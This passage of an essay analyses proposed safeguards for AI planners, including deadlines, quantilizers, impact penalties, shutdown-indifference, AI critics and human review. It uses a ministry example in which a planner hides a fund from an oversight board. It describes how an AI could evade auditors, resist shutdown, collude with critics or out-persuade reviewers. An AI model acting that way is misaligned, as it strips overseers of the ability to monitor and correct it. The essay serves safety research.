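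A plan can also gain resources as it goes. Suppose it invests $1 million in a company that sells disease-free seed, and the company doubles in value every year. After seven years the company is worth $128 million, more than the programme's whole budget, and a cap on the ministry's spending would have allowed it. To prevent this, the ministry would have to cap everything the programme controls at any one time, including loans, fees and companies it has founded. Yudkowsky notes a similar obstacle in *Limited AGI*. An AI with a limited task may need only limited powers, but gaining more power is useful "in all sorts of places", and designers would presumably have to prevent it in all of them.

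Drexler would also set a budget for the planner's own thinking, so that it has less scope to come up with perverse plans. In the earlier example of a broad search, cutting the candidates from 1,000 to 100 would lower the chance of finding a way round the board from 63% to about 10%, but the ministry would also lose any good ideas among the other 900. A smaller budget also wouldn't stop the planner from modelling the board, which is part of its task.

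### Deadlines

A deadline reduces what the planner can gain by disabling oversight. Suppose the ministry asks only for a programme to clear the disease from one province within a year, and the board has a 2% chance of halting it in that time. If the other numbers stay the same, Plan A scores 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.784 and Plan B scores 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78. The planner now picks Plan A without needing any instructions about the board.

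This advantage is real, but it is only 0.004. A way round the board that lowered the score by 0.01 instead of 0.02 would score 0.79 and win. If the planner's estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, it would still choose Plan B about 44% of the time. Task length also matters. If the board halted programmes at a steady rate of 2% a year, the fund would raise the score overall in tasks longer than about fifteen months.

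Deadlines may also help against a planner with hidden goals. *Can time preferences make AI safe?* considers an oracle whose makers may have got its goals slightly wrong. Deceiving its users would take time to prepare and longer to benefit the oracle, so the makers set a time after which the oracle places no value on anything that happens. If that time comes early enough, the oracle gains nothing by deceiving its users.

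Some formal arguments that AI systems will resist shutdown also need a long horizon. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They take any set of rewards that makes shutting down an agent's best choice, and swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state that the agent could keep returning to. After the swap, shutting down is no longer the best choice, provided the agent values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones. If the agent values each month's reward at 99% of the previous month's, a reward of 1 every month forever is worth 100 in total. At 50%, the total is 2, and the theorem may no longer apply.

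However, a deadline only limits which outcomes the planner counts, and other people involved in the plan may look further ahead. Suppose a contractor who hopes for ten years of business offers extra crews this year if the ministry pays through a fund that the board can't audit. If the crews add 0.03 to the chance of success, the plan with the fund scores 0.81 and beats Plan A. The planner gives no weight to years two to ten, but it chooses a plan that serves the contractor's long-term interest in exchange for help this year.

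A deadline also makes the planner indifferent to later damage. A soil treatment that clears the disease by December and leaves the fields barren two years later would score very well. Drexler writes that when a task is bounded, remote and long-term effects "contribute no value", so the system doesn't actively pursue them. But it also doesn't avoid them unless the score penalizes them.

### Capped aims

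The eradication score already has a maximum, which the country reaches when it is free of the disease. The planner can still prefer Plan B, because Plan B raises the chance of reaching that maximum from 0.72 to 0.78.

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses the example of Disney's sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick gets a score of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full before 1 p.m., and 0 otherwise. The goal involves only one cauldron, it has a deadline, and the score can't exceed 1. But the broomstick maximises its expected score, and it can never be certain that the cauldron is full, because its cameras might be faulty or its memory might be wrong. Another bucket always makes success slightly more likely, so it keeps pouring until the workshop floods.

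Bostrom makes the same argument in his 2014 book, using the example of an AI that has to make at least a million paperclips. After making them, it still assigns a tiny probability to having miscounted, and the best use of its resources is to reduce that probability.

A planner can have a large incentive to get round its overseers even when its programme is nearly certain to succeed. Suppose an uninterrupted programme succeeds 99.9% of the time and the board halts one programme in 100. The programme then fails about 1.1% of the time, and halts cause about nine-tenths of those failures. If the planner wants to raise the chance of success from 99% to 99.9%, the board is almost the only obstacle.

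One response is satisficing, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. Arbital's version lets the broomstick follow any policy with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. The broomstick then gains nothing by pouring in more water, and Arbital tentatively counts this as a properly bounded task. But the rule still allows the broomstick to flood the workshop, since that also gives at least a 95% chance of a full cauldron, and the broomstick could go on to destroy the world after 1 p.m. without breaking the rule. Bostrom similarly objects that the plan most likely to succeed also passes the threshold and may be the first one the AI thinks of.

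The ministry would have to choose its threshold carefully. At 0.7, both programmes pass, and the result depends on which one the planner finds first. At 0.75, only Plan B passes, so an official who chose that threshold as a precaution would unknowingly require the harmful plan.

Arbital adds that a limit on the main goal is not enough if some process inside the AI still tries to do something "as far as possible", such as saving memory. The same applies to the steps of a plan. A programme that aims only for a 70% chance of success might still tell a contractor to minimise delays, which would give the contractor a reason to avoid inspections, since every inspection causes a delay.

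### Quantilizers

Satisficing leaves open which of the acceptable plans the system will pick. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes the behaviour researchers would like, in which an AI asked to paint one car pink does so and stops, without trying to perfect the twentieth decimal place of its score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced a paper in which Jessica Taylor proposed a more exact way to limit a search. Her motivating case was a system that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

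A quantilizer starts with a distribution of plans that people trust, such as the programmes that competent officials would write. It ranks them by score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random in proportion to their original probabilities. Leaving out the rest makes each remaining plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, so

expected harm from the chosen plan ≤ (1 ÷ *q*) × expected harm from a trusted plan

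If *q* is 0.01 and a trusted plan has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the quantilizer's plan has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. Unlike a satisficer or a maximiser, the quantilizer has this limit even if the score is badly wrong, because the limit doesn't depend on the score.

This protection depends on the trusted plans being as safe as people think. In the earlier example, 2% of officials' programmes weakened oversight. With *q* at 0.5, at most 4% of the quantilizer's plans would do so, but with *q* at 0.02 the limit is 100%, which gives no protection. It would also be hard to show that a disaster is a one-in-a-million event. If a ministry examined 3,000 past programmes and found no disasters, it could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about one in 1,000. With *q* at 0.01, the limit on the chance of a disastrous plan would then be 10%.

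The calculation also assumes that a plan does the same harm whether the quantilizer or an official picks it. This assumption could fail if the board had always caught a certain kind of mistake but stopped looking for it once the plans came from a machine.

A quantilizer would struggle with very hard goals. Suppose only one trusted plan in 100,000 would work, and the score ranks it first. With *q* at 0.01, the quantilizer would pick that plan one time in 1,000. To pick it every time, *q* would have to be one in 100,000, which would raise the limit on disasters from one in 10,000 to one in ten. Conditioning a predictor on success stops protecting against disasters for the same reason.

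Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. Suppose the ministry quantilizes each monthly plan separately, with *q* at 0.01, and a disaster requires one particular plan in March and another in June. If officials would produce that pair one time in a million, the quantilizer could produce it up to 100 × 100 times as often, or one time in 100. If the disaster instead required three particular plans, and officials would produce all three one time in a million, the limit would be 100%.

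### Task-directed AI and side effects

Yudkowsky also wants the first powerful AI systems to have bounded tasks. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do a very wide range of work, that follows a series of orders requiring limited effort. The alternative is an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own authority. A task-directed AI can ask its users questions before and during the work, it needs less power, and describing one task safely may be easier than describing everything people value.

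This is fairly close to Drexler's picture of services, except that Drexler considers the limits natural, while Yudkowsky considers most of them unsolved. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, gives the example of an AI told to paint all cars pink without filling every part of the universe it can reach with pink cars. The Arbital entry suggests that moving to bounded tasks might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also warns that users will be tempted by such an AI for as long as they have it. A minister who wanted to get rid of the board, for instance, could order a plan for doing so.

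One unsolved problem is how to penalise side effects. The obvious method is to measure how much a plan changes the world and subtract a penalty for each unit of change. Suppose Plan A causes 100 units of change through its quarantines and new seed, and the fund in Plan B adds one more. To outweigh Plan B's advantage of 0.06, the penalty would have to exceed 0.06 per unit. Plan A's total penalty would then be more than 6, while complete success is worth only 1, so the planner would recommend doing nothing.

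Plan B might even score better on the measure. Halting a programme leaves contractors unpaid and fields half cleared, which might count as 20 units of change. A 10% chance of a halt therefore adds an average of two units to Plan A, while the fund adds only one to Plan B.

A planner could also add steps that hide or reverse a programme's effects, which researchers call offsetting. Healthy crops mean larger harvests and lower grain prices. If the penalty compares prices with what they would have been without the programme, the planner could reduce the penalty by having officials destroy the extra grain. A participant in the discussion under *Task-directed AGI* warns that a naive penalty ends with "the whole universe maximized to minimize 'impact'", because a powerful system would take control of everything that might otherwise change.

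That participant still thinks penalties are promising. An AI that avoids needless effects and reports the large ones to its users might be much easier to build than one that understands all human values. The other main participant doubts this, because the AI would still have to predict what its users consider harmful.

The crop-disease case supports the doubt. A planner that reported only large effects would report the quarantines but leave out the fund, which is a minor change to the accounts. Drexler's version penalises only unintended effects that people would care about. This is more promising than counting units of change, but it has the same weakness as his other checks, because something still has to recognise what the fund does.

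### Indifference to when the work stops

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, tries to remove the incentive to resist shutdown without imposing a deadline or teaching the system what counts as harm. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly an agent's whole life until someone shuts it down. The agent prefers some ten-step lives to other ten-step lives, but has no preference between any ten-step life and any five-step one. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent with no preference between two lives chooses between them at random. He and his colleagues have trained simple agents to do this by reducing their reward when they keep choosing lives of the same length.

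Thornley argues that a competent agent of this kind will never pay to change its chances of living longer. He imagines an agent that only wants paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. It makes one paperclip in its first step if it allows this and none if it resists, because resisting takes effort. If it survives to a second step, it makes two more. Allowing shutdown gives it a 10% chance of reaching that step, and resisting gives it a 90% chance:

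allow: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips on average

resist: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 paperclips on average

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip rather than 0 in the short life, and 3 rather than 2 in the long one, so the agent allows it.

The ministry's planner stops after an hour anyway, but a developer could apply the same rule to the length of the programme. If the programme runs for ten years, Plan A succeeds 80% of the time and Plan B 78%. If the board halts it, both fail. Plan A is better in one case and no worse in the other, so the planner chooses it whatever probability it assigns to a halt, as long as that probability is above zero under both plans. Thornley expects any competent system to meet this condition. Unlike the penalties and credits discussed earlier, this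 rule needs no carefully chosen number, and it works even if the fund is never identified as a way to bypass the board.

But the rule rejects the fund only because the fund lowers the chance of success by 0.02. If paying contractors separately also saved enough paperwork to free staff for the fields, Plan B would be better in the ten-year case and the planner would choose it. Thornley's result likewise covers only situations in which the agent loses something by resisting shutdown.

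The rule also rejects good ways of keeping a programme going. Suppose Plan D is Plan A with regular tests of village wells for pesticide. Like the fund, the tests lower the chance of success without a halt by 0.02, but they cut the chance of a halt from 10% to 1% because the board has less to object to. Plan D's overall chance of success is 0.99 × 0.78, or about 77%, against 72% for Plan A. A planner that ignores the chance of a halt would still leave out the tests, for the same reason it would leave out measures to evade the board: both lower the chance of success when there is no halt.

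Thorstad makes this objection with a small grid in which agents collect coins. An agent's run lasts two steps, or five if it presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button, while an agent trained by Thornley's method presses it only about half the time and so collects fewer coins on average. Thorstad points out that you can make this loss as large as you like by adding coins that only the longer run can reach. The ministry could avoid a similar loss by requiring the well tests in its request, but it would have to think of them first.

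### Many bounded tasks in one programme

A series of short tasks can serve an aim that has no end, such as keeping the country free of the disease for good. Drexler accepts that, across the whole economy, AI services would together acquire resources, improve technology and protect themselves, even if every service had a bounded task. He calls these tendencies "tropisms", after the way plants grow towards light, and warns against treating them as the will of a single agent.

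That is a fair warning, but an overseer can lose power without anyone planning it. Suppose the ministry commissions ten one-year programmes. Each planner cuts the board's reports by a tenth to free some staff for the fields, and none gains anything from keeping the board uninformed. After ten years the board receives 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the information it started with. A penalty for side effects might not stop this if each planner compared its programme only with the year before. Comparing every programme with the arrangements in year one would reveal the whole decline.

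The way the ministry renews plans could also favour evasion. Suppose 100 regional offices each follow a one-year plan, and two of them happen to have plans that keep the board uninformed. Each year the board halts 2% of the other plans, and the ministry replaces each halted plan with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving one. After ten years only about 2.4% of the plans would keep the board uninformed, so this selection is slow. It would be much faster if the ministry gave every office the plan that drew the fewest objections from the board.

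## Whether human review can catch a dangerous plan

Nearly every safeguard discussed so far works better if somebody reads the plan and recognises what the separate fund would do. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could do this for the most powerful plans. His example, in the emails and conversation collected in Shah and Yudkowsky, is a superintelligence that designs nanomachinery. Its plan would be megabytes of instructions for small manipulators that lay trillions of atoms in place, and "no human could possibly check what all those instructions were supposed to do".

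A person could read a megabyte of English, about 170,000 words, in roughly eleven hours, but working out what the finished machinery does would be harder. Yudkowsky thinks optimists overlook this because they describe AI's help in abstract terms. They imagine recipes for protein factories that build more advanced nanotechnology when asked how powerful the help is, but a hint that helps a mathematician prove a theorem when asked how safe it is. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* claims more generally that no output of such an AI is both simple enough for people to check and powerful enough to save the world once they have checked it.

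It is reasonable to ask optimists for a concrete plan and then judge together how powerful it is and how easily people can check it. An official could understand any page of the crop-disease programme, but the programme would not save the world, so it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim.

Shah thought that people might notice where a plan was leading, and he saw a real chance that this would be enough protection until AI could do the world-saving task. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about whether plans become powerful enough for that task before they become too complicated to check. The ministry's problem is more ordinary, since its officials would understand the fund if they thought about it but first have to notice it among 300 pages.

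### AI critics and collusion

Drexler proposes using a variety of AI critics to help the reviewers, and he expects this to work even if the critics and the planner are all superintelligent. The usual objection is that the critics would collude with the planner to deceive people.

He answers that such collusion is fragile. It is easiest when there are only a few systems, when they have similar histories and aims, and when they deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. Developers can avoid these conditions by using many critics with different training and opposed objectives, running fixed copies that remember nothing from earlier cases, and giving each copy only the information its task requires. Every critic would have to take part in the deception, because it ends if even one exposes the bad step.

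If ten critics each had an independent 50% chance of going along with a deception, all ten would do so only about one time in 1,000. If they were copies of one model and always behaved alike, all ten would do so half the time. Drexler concludes that adding untrustworthy systems can make the whole arrangement safer if the systems differ.

This is a good answer to the fear of a conspiracy, but Plan B could pass review without one, because the critics could all be honest and still overlook the fund. Suppose each critic misses one bad plan in five. If their mistakes were independent, five critics would all miss a bad plan about three times in 10,000. But if one bad plan in ten had a fault none of them could recognise, they would miss at least 10% of bad plans however many critics the ministry added. Shared blind spots are likely, since language models from different companies learn from much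 of the same text.

More critics would also raise more false alarms. If each of ten critics wrongly objected to 5% of good plans, and their mistakes were independent, about 40% of good plans would draw at least one objection. The ministry would then need people to judge the objections.

To guide the critics, Drexler suggests training a machine-learning system to predict what people object to, using news, history, fiction, court records and moral philosophy. Volunteers could try to fool it with difficult cases. Its training data would include many accounts of officials who hid money from auditors. When the system predicted that people would be concerned but couldn't predict whether they would approve, it could refer the question to them, so they could save their attention for the doubtful steps.

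He points out that predicting whether people would approve of an event is different from predicting the event. A model of disapproval can therefore judge consequences that somebody has forecast, but may miss those that nobody foresaw. Such a model should help with Plan B, because the planner forecast that the board would never find grounds to halt the programme. A critic that received this forecast would probably object, but one that received only page 140, with its dull paragraph on payment arrangements, might not. The ministry should therefore give its critics the planner's predictions about the board as well as the finished document.

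Drexler concedes that the standards for approval may be fairly simple for a self-driving car but intractable for tasks that broadly affect human affairs. The ministry's programme falls between the two. Its critics would need some knowledge of politics and public administration but would not have to settle what makes a society good.

### The arithmetic of a filter

Suppose the planner has 1,000 candidate programmes, of which 20 are bad, and reviewers catch 95% of the bad ones without ever rejecting a good one. If they review every candidate, one bad programme and 980 good ones will pass on average, so about 0.1% of the programmes that pass are bad.

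Reviewers rarely have time to read 1,000 long programmes, so the planner might submit only the 20 with the highest scores. If bypassing the board raises a programme's score, those 20 may include most of the bad programmes.

| What the reviewers read | Bad programmes | Good programmes | Bad ones that pass, on average | Bad share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 candidates | 20 | 980 | 1 | 0.1% |
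| 20 candidates drawn at random | 0.4 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.1% |
| The planner's top 20 | 18 | 2 | 0.9 | 31% |

The reviewers are equally good in all three cases. The difference comes from the odds before the review, since

odds that a passed plan is bad = odds that a submitted plan is bad × share of bad plans that reviewers miss

If reviewers read 20 programmes instead of 1,000, they would have fifty times as long for each and would presumably catch more bad ones. But to bring the share of bad programmes in the top 20 back down to 0.1%, they could miss only about one bad programme in 9,000.

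The random sample would be much safer, and it would lower the best score less than one might expect. On average, the best of 20 random candidates scores higher than about 95% of all candidates. The ministry would lose the very highest scores, but those are the most likely to come from getting around the board.

The danger returns if the ministry chooses by score after the review. Suppose the reviewers read all 1,000 programmes and the ministry adopts the highest-scoring one that passes. If the 18 bad programmes are scattered at random among the top 20, the ministry will adopt a bad one about 25% of the time. If they fill the top 18 places, the chance rises to about 60%, because the reviewers would have to catch all 18 to prevent this. The 0.1% figure applies only if the ministry picks from the approved programmes without regard to their scores.

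These results assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If all 18 programmes used the same audit-proof fund, the reviewers would probably recognise it in all of them or in none, and the ministry would adopt a bad programme at most 5% of the time. A planner that finds many different ways to evade the board is therefore harder to filter than one that repeats the same trick.

### When checking is easier than finding

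People can often check an answer they could not have found. A mathematician may spend years looking for a proof, but once somebody writes it out in a formal language, a simple program can confirm each step. Every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so nobody needs to understand the whole proof to check it. Finished software is also fairly easy to check if people can run it many times on cases with known answers, although tests cover only the cases somebody thought of.

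A ten-year programme has neither advantage, because its steps depend on predictions and nobody can run it in advance. If it relies on 30 independent claims about crops, contractors and weather, and a reviewer is 98% sure of each, the chance that all 30 are true is only about 55%. Steps that are harmless separately may also be harmful together. A programme with 300 steps has 44,850 pairs of steps, and a reviewer who spent one minute on each pair would need about 750 hours.

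Effects on institutions are particularly hard to catch because the relevant facts may be missing from the document. Page 140 describes how the ministry will pay its contractors. It leaves out that the board learns about problems mainly by reading the contractors' accounts, so a reviewer has to know that already.

Part of this problem could be made easier to check, more like a proof. The ministry could require every plan to list each report and power the board has now, and to identify the step that preserves it. A clerk could check that list in an afternoon and would find the missing accounts. Reviewers would have several hundred definite questions to answer instead of a vague one about institutions, though the list would not help with protections nobody had thought to include.

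"Eliciting Latent Knowledge," by Christiano and colleagues, introduced the problem of tampered cameras, which illustrates how careful checking can still fail. In its main example, an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond, and people judge its plans by the video it predicts. One plan traps a thief, while another lets the thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. Both videos end with the same view of a diamond, so a reviewer could approve either plan.

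To predict the second video correctly, the AI must represent in some form that the diamond is gone. The report's problem is how to train the AI to tell people so. Trainers can mark only the answers they can check. On those, an AI that reports what it knows gets the same marks as one that says whatever a person watching the video would believe. The two would differ only in cases like the theft, where the trainers can't tell which answer is right.

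For the ministry, the board's findings are like this camera. Because the board can't see Plan B's accounts, officials who compared the two programmes by their predicted audit findings would conclude that Plan B was better run. They would learn more by asking what share of the payments the board could inspect, since hiding the accounts lowers that share.

### How well people review plans

The most direct evidence comes from *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), a study in which 248 people worked with an assistant built on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging money or booking a flight, and then carried it out. Half the participants could edit the plans and half could step in while the assistant carried them out, so the four groups could do one, the other, both or neither. Three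 of the original plans were sound and three were flawed.

For each task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. Depending on the task and the group, between 75% and 97% judged correctly when the original plan was sound, but only 3% to 27% did when it was flawed. Participants who could edit plans judged no better on average than those who couldn't.

These figures make the participants look somewhat worse than they were, because the study counted any plan below the top quality rating as one to distrust. One of the flawed plans still gave a correct result 78% of the time when the assistant worked without help. The currency task is a fairer test. The assistant could take only one action per step, as a tutorial had explained, but the plan put two transactions into one step. The plan never gave a correct result unless somebody edited it, yet 80% to 89% of the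 people who couldn't edit it said they trusted it.

Editing raised the average quality of that plan from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale, but it lowered the quality of all three sound plans. Across all six tasks, average quality fell slightly, from 3.8 to about 3.6 or 3.7. The ministry's officials would know their subject better than these online participants and have longer to read. But they would have a much longer plan to check, and its worst step would help the programme succeed, so they couldn't find it by looking for mistakes.

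People can become less careful when checking work that succeeds at its task. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong with no obvious sign. Participants often missed the hidden defects while feeling very confident. Some made only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. Plan B resembles these hidden defects because a reviewer who tested whether the programme would eradicate the disease would be reassured.

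A planner's good reputation could also weaken review. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers working from a written prompt checked drafts, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewers looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When it gave the rate as 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Across all versions of the experiment, reviewers corrected the error whenever they looked up a line that exposed it, so the failures came from not looking rather than from a lack of ability. A ministry that had received 20 excellent programmes might likewise read the next one without checking it.

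The ministry could measure its reviewers' catch rate by mixing in plans with known faults. If they caught all of about 60 such plans, it could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in 20 plans with faults of that kind. *Counting the Bandages* cautions that planted defects can overstate how well reviewers detect real ones. It also recommends requiring roughly 3/*q* clean audits before anyone declares review unnecessary for a type of task, where *q* is the error rate at which skipping review becomes acceptable. If the ministry would accept one bad programme in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 clean audits, far more than it could ever collect for ten-year programmes.

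### Review capacity

AI can produce plans much faster than people can read them, and software companies already have this problem with code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI. Its data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they go into the product.

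Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. By April 2026, people reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Suppose a review with a comment catches 95% of bad changes and a silent approval catches none. The fall in the share of reviews with a comment from 39% to 21% would then lower the overall catch rate from about 37% to 20%, even though no reviewer had become less skilled. These assumptions exaggerate the effect, since some silent approvals follow a careful reading and automated reviewers catch some faults.

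The company's measures of quality didn't get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that the company could safely use less human review. He et al. treat it as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The measures would also miss something like Plan B, because nobody reverses a payment system that seems to work well.

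The ministry needs far fewer documents than a software company, so it could avoid this pressure for its main programme. The monthly plans would be harder to manage, especially if every region had its own. With 100 regional offices, officials would receive 1,200 plans a year, or about five every working day. The ministry could limit the number of plans to what its reviewers can read, but would lose some of the speed that made monthly planning attractive.

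### Persuasive planners

Reviewers may also have to resist a planner that argues well. A planner with an acceptance-conditioned score gains nothing by persuading the ministry, but a planner trained by its developers on reviewers' approval does benefit from being persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive current AI systems can be when told to persuade, using four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI or another person.

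AI changed people's ratings by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters', its advantage disappeared, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

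The result about accuracy is more worrying for plan review. Listeners' sense that a speaker had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the speaker's claims that were false (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. If officials are like these listeners, they can't judge a planner's accuracy by how honest it seems, and they need to check its claims against sources it didn't write.

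Hackenburg and colleagues studied conversations with online volunteers about political issues. Officials reading a document with expert colleagues might be harder to persuade. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This fading helps little if officials sign the programme the same week, but it suggests having people who have never spoken to the planner review the programme again later. The ministry could also limit how much the planner writes in support of its plan, but it should not limit the plan itself, because a shorter plan might leave out the details of the fund.

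### What AI critics catch so far

Tests of AI critics give Drexler's proposal mixed support. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave language models pairs of proposed machine-learning experiments, with a single flaw planted in one proposal of each pair, and asked which was sounder. Leading models missed many of the flaws, even though the flaws weren't designed to deceive them. Their answers also depended on which proposal came first.

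*Tampered ML* points out that real review is harder because a proposal may have several weaknesses that affect each other, and the critic has no sound version to compare it with. A ministry could supply one by asking for the best version of each plan that leaves the board's powers alone. A critic that saw Plan A beside Plan B would have only the fund to consider. The ministry should also show the critic the plans in both orders, and have people look at them if its answer changes.

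AI critics have done better with academic papers. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports on trials at two computer-science conferences that gave authors AI feedback. About 92% of participants found the feedback helpful, and 35.4% of theory-paper authors found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. These figures are self-reported and don't measure how many faults the AI missed, but they are good evidence that AI can find serious problems that experts have overlooked in their own work. Theory papers are a favourable case because an author can usually check whether a step in the argument is missing once the AI has pointed to it.

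Structured human checks on AI work seem to help with some kinds of fault more than others. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) compared AI-run social science with and without such checks. The checks made the research more reliable, with the largest gain on a historical dataset that few published studies had used. But in a substantial share of the supervised projects, the design still could not support the causal claims, and this was the hardest problem to fix. A ten-year programme depends heavily on causal claims, including the planner's claim that the board will never find a reason to halt it.

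## Execution by people and the fragility of complex plans

An approved plan has no effect until people carry it out. The ministry's programme needs lawyers, bank staff, field crews and inspectors, who will work from it for ten years and may learn things about it that no reviewer could. Some writers expect these people to notice if the work is leading to a bad outcome. Others expect long plans to break down before they can do much harm.

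### Whether the executors would notice

In the emails in Shah and Yudkowsky, Shah lists several approaches that raise the level of intelligence an AI would need to cause extinction, though they don't solve the safety problem. One is to have a system state plans without executing them. He argues that such a plan could kill everyone only if it were so complicated that the people executing it didn't realise they were heading for an outcome they didn't want.

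This is a good argument about extinction, because nearly everyone who might carry out a plan to cause it would have a reason to stop. The argument is much weaker for the separate fund in Plan B, because officials could fully understand the fund and still accept it.

Divided labour weakens the argument further. A lawyer registers the fund, a bank opens an account, and a clerk changes the address on the contractors' invoices. Each does one ordinary task, and only somebody who knew how the board gets its information could see their combined effect. Suppose 20 people carry out the programme. If each saw all of it and had a 30% chance of recognising the harmful step, at least one would almost certainly recognise it. If each saw only their own part and had a 1% chance, the chance that anyone would recognise it would be about 18%.

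Large undertakings partly make up for this by employing more people. If each of 500 executors had a 1% chance of becoming suspicious, the chance that at least one would is more than 99%. But this assumes that their chances are independent and that each person's part reveals something about the plan. A bank clerk who became suspicious would also need somebody to tell, and the obvious place to report it is the ministry that set up the fund. The board could help by giving executors a way to contact it directly.

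People can follow some instructions without being able to tell what they will produce, as in Yudkowsky's example of people retyping DNA sequences into an email. A reader discussing *You can’t predict a game of pinball* called it an "unrealistic pipe dream" to expect that no AI will ever persuade anyone to make something from instructions they don't understand. Shah can accept this, since he claims only that writing such instructions takes a more capable AI. How much extra time that gives people depends on how AI develops. Shah expects its reasoning to deepen gradually. People would then probably catch some early plans that were slightly too transparent, and become more careful. He thinks Yudkowsky expects a sharper change, which would leave less time to learn.

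Recognizing that a plan is harmful also offers no protection if the people carrying it out approve of the harm. In a draft summary, Shah attributed to Ngo the idea that narrow AI systems could save the world but not destroy it, because people would only carry out plans to save it. Ngo replied that he didn't endorse this, and that plenty of people would be willing to use such systems to do things that could destroy the world.

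A minister who welcomed the separate fund would be a milder case, and could choose staff who felt the same way. If 5% of officials would knowingly help, the chance that six picked at random would all be willing is about one in 64 million. But in a ministry with 2,000 officials, the minister would have about 100 willing ones to choose from.

### Fifty steps

Suppose the programme has 50 steps, all of which have to work, and each has an independent 95% chance of working. Then

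chance that all 50 work = 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%

People usually fix some of what goes wrong. If they repair four failures in five, each step stays broken only 1% of the time, and the chance of success rises to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. A forecast that ignored repairs would be too low by a factor of nearly eight.

Failures also tend to cluster. Suppose nine ministries in ten carry out every step correctly, while the tenth fails at half of them. The average step still works 95% of the time, but the whole programme works 90% of the time. The planner's estimate of 80% for an uninterrupted programme must allow for much repair or clustering. Without either, a programme of 300 steps would reach 80% only if each step failed less than once in 1,300 attempts.

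The need for repairs gives some support to Shah's argument, because people repair a step better when they know what it is for. A clerk who doesn't know why the invoices have a new address might assume it is a mistake and send them to the board instead. Suppose people repaired four in five failures when they knew the purpose of each step, but only two in five when they didn't. Hiding the purpose of every step would then cut the plan's chance of success from 60% to 22%. But Plan B requires hiding the purpose of only one or two steps, and hiding it for two of the 50 would still leave the chance at about 58%.

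### Intelligence and long-range strategy

Barak and Edelman (2022) argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that unpredictability limits how much intelligence can improve a long-range strategy. They expect forecasting errors to grow with the horizon until a sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. AI should therefore have its greatest advantage in work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or software, and a much smaller one in running a company or a country. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have a significant advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

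Barak and Edelman contrast an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. The adviser explains how a decision will improve a measure people understand, such as market share. The chief executive follows a strategy that has no short explanation, so the company has to trust it blindly. They see little or no evidence that such "three-dimensional chess" pays off in the real world.

That seems plausible, but Plan B is simple. An adviser could justify it in one sentence, by saying that boards halt one programme in ten and that this board will never find grounds to halt this one. Officials would also understand the benefit, which is a 78% chance of success instead of 72%.

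Barak and Edelman also use "short-term" differently from writers who call a planner myopic. They classify a system by how far ahead its goal reaches, so producing a company's strategy for the next decade counts as a long-term goal even if the system writes it in a minute. The ministry's planner would be a long-term system by this definition, so their claims about the safety of short-term systems don't cover it.

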